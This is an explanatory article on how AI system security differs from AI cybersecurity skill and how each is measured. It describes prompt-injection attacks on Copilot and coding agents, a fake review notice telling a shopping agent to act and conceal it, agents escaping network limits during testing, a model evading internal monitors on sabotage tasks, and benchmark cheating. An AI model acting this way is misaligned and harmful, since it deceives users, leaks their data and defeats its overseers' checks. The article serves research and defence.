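# Measuring whether an AI system is secure, as distinct from how well AI performs security tasks

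## What an AI system consists of and what it means for it to be secure

The security of an AI system is its ability to keep to a set of rules while someone is trying to make it break them. An AI system is the whole deployed product, which consists of the underlying model (the trained neural network that reads text or images and produces the next output), the software around the model, its tools, its data and the machines it runs on. Engineers do not yet agree on how to measure the security of such a system. *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* (Goldman, 2026) reports on a meeting of practitioners and standards bodies who had not settled even what such a measurement would mean. Part of the difficulty is that "AI security" can also mean using AI to do security work.

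Suppose a company gives its staff an agent, an AI system whose model can take actions through tools. This agent reads the company's mail, opens its shared files, writes and runs code, and sends messages. A buyer might ask whether the agent can find flaws in other software and whether a stranger's email can make it leak the company's files, but the answer to one question is almost no help in answering the other.

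In a skill benchmark, testers give the model software to attack, defend or repair and count its successes. Nobody sends the model a hostile email during such a test, so the score doesn't measure how it would respond to one. In a security assessment, the agent is the target, and testers try to make it violate its own rules. *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), published by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), states that a model that does well on security tasks "is not necessarily a secure model". BIML, a research group co-founded by the software-security specialist Gary McGraw, argues more broadly for assurance, meaning confidence based on how people designed, built, reviewed and maintained a system. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, likewise separates attacks on agents from attackers'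 use of agents against others.

Greater capability can even increase the risk. An agent that runs code is more useful to a hijacker than one that only summarises mail, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that each new tool increases both an agent's usefulness and its exposure.

### Security policy

A claim that a system is secure has to specify which rules the system must follow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, defines a security policy as a set of constraints on actions and information flows. An authorised user, an administrator or the developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads from outside may loosen it.

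Computer security has long sorted such constraints into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and *Trust No AI* (2024) applies the same division to attacks on language models. Confidentiality means information reaches only the people entitled to it. The company's agent would breach it by sending draft contracts to an outsider. Integrity means nobody changes data or code without authorization. It fails if a stranger's email leads the agent to alter the payroll program, even if no secret gets out. Availability means the system keeps working for its authorized users. It fails if one crafted message keeps the agent so busy that staff get no replies.

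Under the definition in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a forbidden action is not a violation if the system blocks it in time. Suppose a hostile email manipulates the model into requesting that a file be sent to an outside address. A reference monitor, a component outside the model that checks every action against the policy before the system carries it out, refuses the request. The attacker has manipulated the model, but the policy has not been violated. How often attackers can manipulate the model is therefore different from how often the company loses files, and testing the model alone measures only the first.

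The definition also makes security relative to the policy. If the company's policy lets the agent send any file to any address, the agent can send the files outside the company without violating it. The researchers acknowledge that enforcing a policy does not show that it captures what its owners wanted, and they consider checking this an open research problem.

### Threat model, prompt injection and jailbreak

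A threat model states what needs protection, from whom, and what access, information and resources the attacker has. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) gives one for a real flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in Microsoft's office programs that reads its user's mail and files much as the example agent does. The attacker wants sensitive information from an organisation's internal files or messages. They have no account there and cannot query Copilot, but they can email an employee. The employee occasionally uses Copilot for ordinary work, and Copilot can read whatever the employee can. The paper also lists the existing defences, including a classifier that screens incoming text for planted instructions.

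Each of these lines limits what a test result means. A finding about outsiders with an email address does not apply to a dishonest employee, who can question Copilot repeatedly and watch how it responds. The list also omits the attacker budget, which is the number of attempts and the time, money and access that a test grants. The budget matters most when an attacker is adaptive, studying the defence and changing the attack in response, rather than working from a fixed list of attack texts. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security worked adaptively when they discovered EchoLeak, getting past one safeguard after another.

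EchoLeak was a prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in content a model reads to make it act against its user or operator. Language models are vulnerable to this because the operator's instructions, the user's request and the text of a retrieved email all reach the model as one stream of tokens, the fragments of text that it processes, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from other content. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection but is the attacker in a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should refuse. For example, an employee might persuade the company's agent to write malicious software.

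The literature does not always distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection. The Frontier Model Forum calls it "direct" prompt injection when users type the malicious content themselves, and Reddy and Gujral list a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak among their examples of prompt injection. The distinction still matters for measurement because the attackers have different access. A jailbreaker sees each refusal and can try again immediately, while someone who emails instructions to a company may see nothing until the company's data arrives.

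Researchers have repeatedly found ways to make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data. *Trust No AI* describes a flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email led Copilot to fetch private mail and place it in a link, though the theft succeeded only if the user clicked. EchoLeak, which Aim reported to Microsoft in early 2025, needed no click. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more no-click attack chains in Copilot. Each began with an email that the victim never opened, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). Microsoft has patched all of these flaws, and EchoLeak and ReLeak have no known victims. The demonstrations, the latest of which came from a company that sells protection for AI systems, show that such leaks were possible but not how often they occur. Outside these demonstrations, the security firm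 Barracuda has found real phishing emails built to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human readers, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026).

### Security and reliability

An AI agent can leak passwords without an attacker being involved. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead collected all the variables set on the computer and exposed live passwords. This is a failure of reliability, which is how consistently a system does its job properly when nobody is looking for cases where it fails.

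An accident may do the same damage as an attack, but the average failure rate on ordinary mail predicts only how often accidents will happen. If the company's agent mishandles one ordinary email in 100,000 and receives a thousand a day, it will have an accident about every hundred days, which the company may decide to accept. An attacker who discovers which wording causes the failure can send it repeatedly, and the agent will then fail far more often than that average suggests. Repairs also last less well against attackers. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, told Goldman that no finite set of guardrails holds against every adversarial prompt, so the security of AI systems is not something to be "solved once and done".

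Some specialists define security more broadly, to include accidents as well as attacks. The Frontier Model Forum includes accidental harm to users in agent security, though it lists measuring reliability without hostile input as a separate task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets the goal of preventing forbidden actions whatever their cause. That goal makes sense for building defences, because a monitor that stops passwords from leaving the company prevents both accidental leaks and theft. A tester, however, has to decide where the inputs come from, and a sample of ordinary work will seldom contain the message that a determined attacker would write.

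In 2026, during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents got around their network restrictions and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident fits neither description neatly, since no outsider was directing the agents, but it belongs with security because the agents themselves were searching for a way past the barriers. A threat model may therefore have to include the system's own model as an adversary.

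### The four layers of an agent

*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent's Zhuque Lab, divides an agent's exposure to attack into four layers.

The infrastructure consists of the server that runs the model, the gateways and consoles around it, and their configuration files. If the company runs its own model server and leaves it open to the internet without a password, an intruder can use the expensive hardware or copy the model without having to write a clever email.

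Tools and add-ons connect the agent to everything else. Many are MCP servers, programs that offer tools to a model through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Others are skill packages (unrelated to skill benchmarks), which are installable bundles of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. Ordinary programming errors occur in these tools and add-ons. A malicious tool description can also steer the agent, because the model reads each description as trusted text.

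Runtime behaviour covers what the agent does in use, such as revealing its operator's confidential instructions, misusing a tool, or acting on orders hidden in an email. The remaining layer is the underlying model, where the concern is how well its trained refusals resist jailbreaks.

Runtime behaviour is what all the components do together, rather than a separate component like a server or a mail connector. Those components include the harness, the software that manages the model's prompts, memory and sequence of steps. The Frontier Model Forum has no behaviour layer and lists the harness and the system's guardrails separately. Its brief is about controls and advises each party to look after the layers it can change. Yang and colleagues had a different purpose and drew their boundaries according to what it takes to prove that a flaw exists.

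### Four classes of evidence

| Layer | Class of evidence | A finding about the example agent |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Signature: a known pattern, visible from outside | The model server reports a version with a published flaw |
| Tools and add-ons | Semantic: the meaning of code or descriptions | The mail connector's code does more than its description admits |
| Runtime behaviour | Behavioural: the actions of the running system | After reading a test email, the agent sends out a dummy file |
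| Underlying model | Statistical: a rate over many attempts | The model complies with a certain share of disguised harmful requests |

For each layer, Yang and colleagues name the weakest class of evidence that can establish a sound finding. From this they derive an evidence sufficiency principle, under which an assessment is valid only if it can produce the kind of evidence that the property in question requires. A scanner that matches version numbers can prove that a server is out of date, but it cannot detect whether the agent reveals confidential instructions in conversation. Reading source code does not show how a closed agent acts when it runs, and testing one hostile prompt cannot show that a model resists a family of them. Running an unsuitable test for longer does not make its evidence sufficient. They add that assessors should use the least resource-intensive method that yields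 sufficient evidence. For example, using a language model to find outdated servers would be slower and less reproducible than using a simple list of rules.

The principle also explains why a skill benchmark cannot settle the question about the stranger's email. The benchmark produces plenty of behavioural and statistical evidence, but all of it is about what the model does to other software.

The pairing of layers with evidence is less firm than the principle, though it works for showing that a flaw exists. A single dummy file reaching the wrong recipient proves that the agent can leak, so the Tencent tool stops probing for a type of flaw once it has confirmed one instance. Showing that an agent does not leak, or leaks only rarely, is much harder and requires statistical evidence whichever layer the flaw is in. Yang and colleagues put prompt injection in the behaviour layer and jailbreaks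 in the model layer, but in both cases the same model's output can vary from run to run, so an agent that passes ten trials could still fail the eleventh.

The usual statistic is the attack success rate, which commonly means either the share of single attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal or the share of scenarios in which the attacker reaches it within *k* attempts. The two can differ widely. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes fifty attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

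### A leak across several layers

EchoLeak is hard to assess by examining one layer at a time. An outsider emailed an employee, and Copilot later retrieved the email while answering an unrelated request. The classifier for planted instructions missed it. A filter meant to remove outside links from Copilot's answer missed the link that the email had caused the model to write. The employee's program then sent data out while displaying the answer, despite a rule limiting which sites it could contact. Reddy and Gujral attribute the leak to the whole chain, and each of these safeguards had to fail for the data to get out without the employee clicking a link.

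A signature scan would have found nothing, because Microsoft published its advisory in June 2025, a month after the repair. A reviewer reading the link filter's code might have spotted the gap, but would have had little reason to think it serious without knowing that an email could get the model to exploit it. A behavioural test limited to Copilot's answers would have shown the model acting on a stranger's text, but not the data leaving, because that happened in another program. Statistics on the classifier would have given its miss rate, but not how much harm a miss could do. To prove that a stranger's email could leak files, someone had to send such an email and watch the network for the data.

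The evidence sufficiency principle still holds here, because it depends on what the property requires, and this property requires a test of the whole path. Assigning one class of evidence to each layer does not cover this case. Yang and colleagues list cooperation between the layers, where a finding in one guides the search in the next, as future work.

In June 2026, researchers at the security firm Varonis showed what can happen when nobody does that work. They combined one prompt injection with two ordinary web flaws and could steal a Copilot user's mail and files with a single click. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* says the three flaws could do little harm separately. Microsoft rated the combination ten out of ten for severity.

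## What tests of cybersecurity skill measure

To run a skill benchmark, testers choose a target, such as a program with a known flaw or a simulated office network. They connect the model to tools, usually a command line where it can run programs and read files, and set a goal that a grading program can check. The model issues a command, reads the result and tries something else, until it reaches the goal or runs out of time or money. The score is usually the share of tasks solved.

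Cybench, an early and widely used test, has 40 tasks from professional-level capture-the-flag competitions. In these contests, players break into a deliberately flawed program to obtain a hidden string of text, called a flag. Grading is easy because the model either submits the right string or doesn't. CyberGym uses 1,507 flaws from real software. The model receives a program's source code and a description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The grader runs this input on the program's unrepaired and repaired versions. If only the unrepaired version crashes, the model has reproduced the flaw.

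The best models now solve most of CyberGym. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, scored 85.6%, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Scores this close do little to distinguish the models. David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his company's agents, with extra training and human help, surpassed every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks, and that by the end of 2025 the company considered those benchmarks "totally saturated". Armadin sells a competing kind of test, so it has an interest in making this claim.

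### Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, began replacing capture-the-flag tasks with simulated networks called cyber ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that the older tasks were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. In a range, an attacker has to get into one machine, work out what it connects to and move on to the next.

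AISI's hardest range so far is Zero Energy, whose first results appeared in December 2026. In earlier ranges, the designers planted a weak path for the model to find, but Zero Energy has none. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI built the range over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and the model has to find its own way in without human help.

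| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin adds that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

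AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which normally make a model refuse or stop harmful hacking. No defenders were watching the network and responding, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The models' success is still strong evidence of skill, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but it is weaker evidence of how they would perform against a company whose security staff would notice an intruder and shut off the machine.

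Evading detection seems to be a separate ability from finding and exploiting flaws. The testing laboratory Irregular ran GPT-6 Astra on short tasks that each isolate one skill. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's average success rate at finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its rate at evading detection was 52%, against 51% for the older model. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which the same model broke out of a hardened browser and took control of a hardened operating system. What a model can do evidently depends on the target, the tools and the people directing the test, so a single score for "cyber skill" leaves out a good deal.

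### Tests of defensive skill

Defenders also look for flaws, but they have to repair them without breaking the program and decide which of many suspicious findings are real. In 2026 the UK government tried out frontier models on its own cyber defence work, in weekly in-person sessions led by its Government Cyber Coordination Centre. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026) explains that the government ran the trial because tests in synthetic environments reveal little about real use, and a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean that a model will find and fix real vulnerabilities.

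The consultancy Booz Allen found an example of this gap when it set nine frontier models to look for flaws in software. All nine scored near the maximum on a flaw the testers had planted, but zero on a genuine flaw in a large production library. One model analysed the vulnerable component correctly and then judged it safe. However, The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* points out that Booz Allen's report contradicts the zero scores by crediting Anthropic's models with spotting the genuine flaw. The zeros may therefore reflect how the test was scored rather than a failure on every attempt. One genuine flaw is too few to estimate a detection rate, but the comparison does show that planted flaws can make a model look better at finding flaws than it is.

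### Why the score does not carry over to security

If the company with the mail-reading agent installs GPT-6.2 Astra because the model solved Zero Energy in every run, it knows that the model can break into a well-built network, but not what the agent will do with a hostile email. Adding the operator's secrets to the range would not have changed the score, because the test does not measure whether the model protects them.

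The company is also buying a different system from the one that AISI tested. Evaluators turn safeguards off to measure the most that a model can do, because refusals would hide it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results therefore do not reflect performance in public deployment. OpenAI's own benchmark results for GPT-6 Astra come from a special access programme for defensive work, not the default product. The company's agent also has a mail connector, stored passwords and permissions that no skill benchmark examined. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, points out that a benchmark score measures performance under fixed conditions, not the containment around the model.

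Testing whether an agent can be hijacked is quite different from testing its cybersecurity skill. In one scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star product review. The assistant reads the existing reviews, one of which contains a fake policy notice telling it to post a one-star review instead and tell the user that all went well. Two automated judges grade the result. One checks whether the assistant took the attacker's action, and the other checks whether its reply hid this from the user. The attack succeeds only if both judges find that it did. The assistant needs no hacking skill in this scenario, and it fails if the attack succeeds.

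### A security agent compromised by the code it was checking

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, attacked agents while they were doing security work. In its 2026 study "Friendly Fire," Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf added a malicious program to a copy of an ordinary open-source library, along with text designed to make the program look like a normal part of the project. They then asked a coding agent to test the library's security. The agent read the text, decided that the program was safe and useful for the review, and ran it on the reviewer's computer.

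AI Now's *Exploit Brief* describes successful attacks on Anthropic's Claude Code, running three different Claude models, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, both in their standard configurations. Both products were in a mode where an automatic classifier approves commands that seem safe and passes only the doubtful ones to a person or a further check. The researchers designed the attack for Claude Code, but it worked on Codex without changes. When they asked two of the underlying models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, whether the library's source code contained any prompt injections, neither model found them.

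The attack exploited the agent's assigned task. A person reviewing unfamiliar code might also run a test script that came with it, but a careful reviewer would do so on an isolated machine with nothing worth stealing. AI Now argues that isolation does not fully protect against such attacks, because attackers who can run code may also find a flaw in the isolation software. Its demonstration did not include exploiting such a flaw.

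The experiment shows that skill at security work is not enough to protect an agent. GPT-5.5 had scored 81.8% on CyberGym, yet an agent running it executed an attacker's program during a security review. AI Now goes further, concluding that agents of this kind are unfit for safety-critical and national-security work and that no repair to the model can fix the problem. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it is a proof of concept. It shows that the attack can work on these products but not how often it would, and it cannot rule out every defence that someone might build around the model.

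### Skilled or unskilled, secure or insecure

If skill and security are separate properties, a system can have either one without the other.

| | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
| **Skilled** | No established case; GPT-6 Astra resists attacks better than its predecessor | Codex with GPT-5.5, which ran the malicious program in AI Now's study |
| **Unskilled** | A mail sorter that can only choose a label (hypothetical) | Agents built on GPT-4, which were weak at unaided hacking and easy to redirect |

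GPT-4, released in 2023, is the historical example of a model with low skill and low security. Siddik cites one study in which GPT-4 exploited only 7% of a set of critical, publicly known flaws when it had no descriptions of them, and another in which planted instructions hijacked a GPT-4 agent in about 24% of 1,054 test cases. With descriptions, GPT-4 exploited 87% of the flaws, so its skill was low only without that help. The two studies also used different set-ups, and together they show only that both weaknesses existed in the same underlying model.

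The hypothetical mail sorter shows how a system can be secure with a weak model. It reads each message and assigns one of five labels. It has no passwords and no way to send anything, so an attacker whose email completely controls the model's output can only get that email misfiled. If the company's policy tolerates misfiled mail, the sorter is secure because the surrounding software limits what the model can do. A more skilled model would sort mail better without changing how secure the sorter is.

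No real system can be placed with confidence in the remaining cell, skilled and secure. OpenAI claims only that GPT-6 Astra resists attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. A model could improve on its predecessor in this way and still be hijacked often.

### Whether skill helps a model to resist attack

Skill and security could still be related. Somebody who has studied fraud is harder to defraud, and a model that knows how attackers write phishing emails might recognise one more readily. AI Now's own account contains slight evidence of this. The maintainer of a real software-testing library hid an instruction in it telling AI agents to delete code. Claude Code noticed the instruction and stopped, while some other agents did not. However, the instruction was crude, and Claude Code may have succeeded because of its safeguards rather than any knowledge of hacking.

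GPT-6 Astra is far better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI reports that it also resists attacks better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections", and on a set of jailbreaks meant to obtain hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%. But OpenAI attributes the improvement against jailbreaks to new training aimed at robustness. Developers tend to add skill and safety training to the same new model, so comparing one generation with the next can't separate their effects.

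An experiment could test whether skill at security work makes a model harder to attack. Researchers would give one copy of a model extra training in security work and keep everything else the same, including the safety training and the software around the model. They would then attack both the original and the security-trained copy with the same methods and budget, using attacks that neither had seen in training. If fewer attacks succeeded against the security-trained copy, that would show that skill provides some protection. Comparing many existing models on tests of skill and tests of resistance to attack would take fewer resources but be less conclusive, because developers who invest in a model's security skill may also invest in protecting it.

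In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) found no benchmark that evaluates whether an agent is both effective at security work and safe to deploy, which is what a buyer needs to know. They also observe that current tests of agents cover attacking skill or resistance to manipulation but provide little information about defensive skill.

A model's skill can also make a system less secure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks without being caught. In OpenAI's other tests, the model was less inclined than its predecessor to break security rules. But if a threat model includes the system's own AI model as an adversary, the defences have to hold against whatever that model is able to do.

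### Tests that a model can cheat

A skill score can also be an inaccurate measure of skill. Abdelnabi and colleagues illustrate this with BrokenBench, a hypothetical benchmark in which an agent must find flaws in programs inside a container, a sealed-off part of a computer. The answers are stored outside the container. The agent discovers that it can reach the container system's controls, uses them to read the answers, and submits perfect results without examining any of the programs.

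On most benchmarks, cheating takes a different ability from the one being tested, so an agent that cheats at booking flights has shown nothing about whether it can book them. But an agent that breaks out of BrokenBench has found and exploited a real weakness, so it has shown some hacking skill, though the score records a different achievement. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that the test environment has to be more secure than the target. If the target is a carefully reviewed cryptographic library and the container runs on an average Linux machine, breaking out of the container may well be easier than breaking the library.

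As evidence, they cite a blog post by Hao Wang and others at the University of California, Berkeley. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, a paper from the Berkeley group (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes an automated audit of ten popular agent benchmarks covering software repair, web browsing and general computer use. The auditing program, BenchJack, has a coding agent first map how a benchmark runs and grades its tasks, then search for eight recurring kinds of flaw, and finally build and test a working cheat. A cheat counts only if it follows the benchmark's official procedure and uses no information or actions beyond those available to an ordinary model under test.

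BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws. On nine of the ten benchmarks, its cheats earned near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, the grader runs its tests in an environment that the model's submission can alter, and then accepts the results. A nine-line file was enough to make the tests appear to pass. In WebArena, a test of web browsing, the agent could access the correct answers.

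Repairing the benchmarks was harder than breaking them. One round of repairs stopped almost all of the original cheats, but BenchJack found new ones when Wang and colleagues ran it again. The share of cheatable tasks fell by more than half in only four of the repaired benchmarks. Those four had sounder designs to begin with, and within three rounds of attack and repair the share fell below 10% in all of them and to zero in two. Patches did not help much where the agent and the grader shared an environment, because the fault was in the design.

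The audit measures how easily a model could cheat, and none of the ten benchmarks tests cybersecurity. There is some separate evidence that models do cheat. Wang and colleagues cite a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, that copied about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers from the project's history. After agents working on a security benchmark, ExploitGym, broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI tested for cheating by adding tempting infrastructure to the benchmark's hardest tasks for the model to attack instead. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted this infrastructure in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark environment, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Because GPT-6 Astra is the more skilled model, this suggests that cheating depends on training as well as ability. However, a model that recognised the trap would also avoid it, and Abdelnabi and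 colleagues mention agents on a web-research benchmark that worked out they were being tested and searched for the benchmark online.

Poor grading can inflate scores even when no model cheats. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025) describes a customer-service task where a user wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should check the ticket and refuse, but the grader also accepts an agent that does nothing. Such an agent outscored one of OpenAI's reasoning models.

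Abdelnabi and colleagues first propose that testers stop relying on the model's good behaviour. They recommend isolation enforced by hardware, separate access rights for the agent and the answers, and an independent check that the agent completed the task. They also suggest canaries, which are random values hidden where an honest solver has no reason to look. If one appears in an agent's work, the agent has accessed something it shouldn't have, and the testers should discard its score. A canary detects only an agent that repeats it, so its absence doesn't prove that the agent was honest. They therefore also recommend testing the benchmark before it is used, by telling agents to break it and checking whether they succeed within a set budget.

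### Outdated tasks

Security tasks go out of date quickly because people publish and repair the flaws they involve. A model trained after a flaw became public may have read a full explanation of it, in which case the test partly measures memory rather than the ability to find flaws. Developers can also train models on a benchmark's format, which may raise scores even if the models never see the actual tasks. Abdelnabi and colleagues fear a repeat of what happened with network traffic datasets for testing intrusion detectors, which researchers used for more than a decade although they were obsolete within two years of release.

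OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen material about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new set, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze.

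Memory may not explain the whole drop from 100% to 39.0%, since the newer flaws may have been harder to exploit. Astra also did more than recall known flaws, because while working on the new set it discovered and used two that nobody had reported before. Regardless of how much memory contributed, the refreshed test was more informative than the old one, because once a model scores 100%, a test can't show whether its successor is better.

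Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people buy different things. They suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and adding a live set drawn from recent disclosures and competitions. Agents could write some of the new tasks, although an agent with the same blind spots as the model under test would tend to leave out what that model misses. Testing on real systems in use would be the most current option, but it could damage those systems, and no two models would face exactly the same test.

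### Variation between runs

The same model can solve a task in one attempt and fail it in the next, because its output is partly random and an early choice affects everything that follows. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a new version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, an earlier and less well-defended AISI range with 32 steps, while the previous version succeeded in 3 of 10. Two equally able models could easily differ by that much over ten runs each, so the doubled success rate does not establish that skill doubled.

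The same average success rate also has different consequences for attackers and defenders. If a model completes an attack in 30% of independent runs, an attacker who runs it ten times has about a 97% chance of at least one success. A defender who checks each new program once, using a model with a 30% detection rate, will miss the flaw 70% of the time. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore want testers to repeat every task and publish the mean, the spread of results, the worst case and the frequency of serious failures.

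Repeating a test doesn't help if the grader makes the same mistake every time. In another BrokenBench example, the agent writes a buggy tool for testing a program. When the tool crashes, the agent reports a flaw in the program, and the grader marks the answer correct because it checks only for a crash. BrokenBench proposes recording the agent's actions from outside its environment, including the code it writes, the files it opens and the information it fetches, so that a reviewer can trace the crash to its source.

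Zero Energy does fairly well by these standards. It was new, it had no planted route that a model could have learned about, and AISI published the number of runs with their times and costs. Twelve successes in twelve runs still leave some uncertainty, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty.

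## Measuring how often the underlying model can be hijacked

To measure how easily attackers can hijack a model, testers set up a scenario, such as an assistant summarising a mailbox, and plant a hostile instruction where the model will read it. They then check whether the model follows it. They repeat this with many attacks in many scenarios and report an attack success rate, per attempt or per scenario.

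Suppose there are *n* scenarios with *k* attempts in each, and the attacker succeeds *sᵢ* times in scenario *i*. The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed:

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ (n × k)

The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the *k* attempts succeeds:

(number of scenarios with sᵢ ≥ 1) ÷ n

If testers make 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the success rate per attempt is 2%. The share of scenarios with at least one success could be anywhere from 10%, if all 20 successes fall in the same scenario, to 100%, if two attempts succeed in every scenario.

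The rate per attempt is suited to measuring the risk from an attacker who sends one email to each of thousands of companies. The rate per scenario better reflects the risk from an attacker who keeps writing to the same company, but it means little without *k*, the number of attempts, because more attempts can only raise it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack got through to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The figure rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

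The rate also depends on which attacks the testers count. Gray Swan later ran the public competition that included the shopping assistant and its fake policy notice. By Gray Swan's count, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts worked. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding, about a ninth of its single-attempt rate on the earlier benchmark. The competition counted failed experiments, and an attack succeeded only if the agent also hid the harmful action from the user, while the benchmark used attacks already known to be strong.

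### The b3 benchmark

Running a complete agent for every attack is slow, and the result mixes the model's weaknesses with those of the software around it. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) avoids both problems by testing the model on a snapshot of one moment in an agent's run. Researchers from the security firm Lakera, AISI and two universities built the benchmark, b3 (short for "backbone breaker benchmark").

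Testers can freeze a run because a language model keeps no memory between calls. Each time the agent needs a decision, its software resends the model everything relevant, including the operator's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any retrieved documents. Testers can save that text, insert an attack and submit the result to any model. Bazinska and colleagues call the saved moment a threat snapshot. It also specifies where the attacker can write, what the attacker wants, and how to score the model's output between 0 and 1.

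In one of their examples, a coding assistant reads a file of project rules that an attacker can edit. The attacker wants the assistant to add a malicious package to the code it writes. Testers insert the attack into the text of the rules file and ask the model for its next output. A second model then judges whether that output adds the package or plans to, so the testers don't have to run the code.

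The benchmark consists of 30 snapshots, covering ten applications at three levels of defence each. At the basic level, the operator's instructions contain few security rules. The second level has stricter instructions and, where relevant, additional harmless material for the model to read. The third level uses the basic instructions but has the same model judge its own output.

Good attacks were harder to get than snapshots, so Bazinska and colleagues turned the snapshots into an online game. In it, 947 players tried to manipulate the ten applications, and each player faced one of seven models, assigned at random. The players wrote 194,331 distinct attacks, of which 10,935 passed the game's threshold for success. The researchers reran every successful attack on all seven models and kept the seven attacks with the highest average score for each snapshot, 210 in total. These averaged 0.56,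 compared with 0.18 for the attacks the team released publicly. The team withheld the 210 partly so that developers could not tune their models to them.

For each application, this left 21 attacks. The researchers tried every one at all three levels of defence, five times each, which comes to 3,150 scored outputs per model. The vulnerability score *V* is an average of averages:

V = (1/30) Σ over snapshots · (1/21) Σ over attacks · (1/5) Σ over repetitions of the score

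A lower *V* is better. The score gives partial credit and comes from attacks chosen for their strength, so Kimi K2 Thinking's 0.34 doesn't mean that a third of attackers would succeed against it. Bazinska and colleagues computed the published confidence intervals by resampling the repeated scores while holding the snapshots and attacks fixed. The intervals therefore cover the randomness in a model's output, but not the chance involved in which attacks the players found. The researchers examined that separately by changing the selection of attacks. The ranking of models stayed largely stable, and the quality of the attacks affected it most.

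### Reasoning, size and capability

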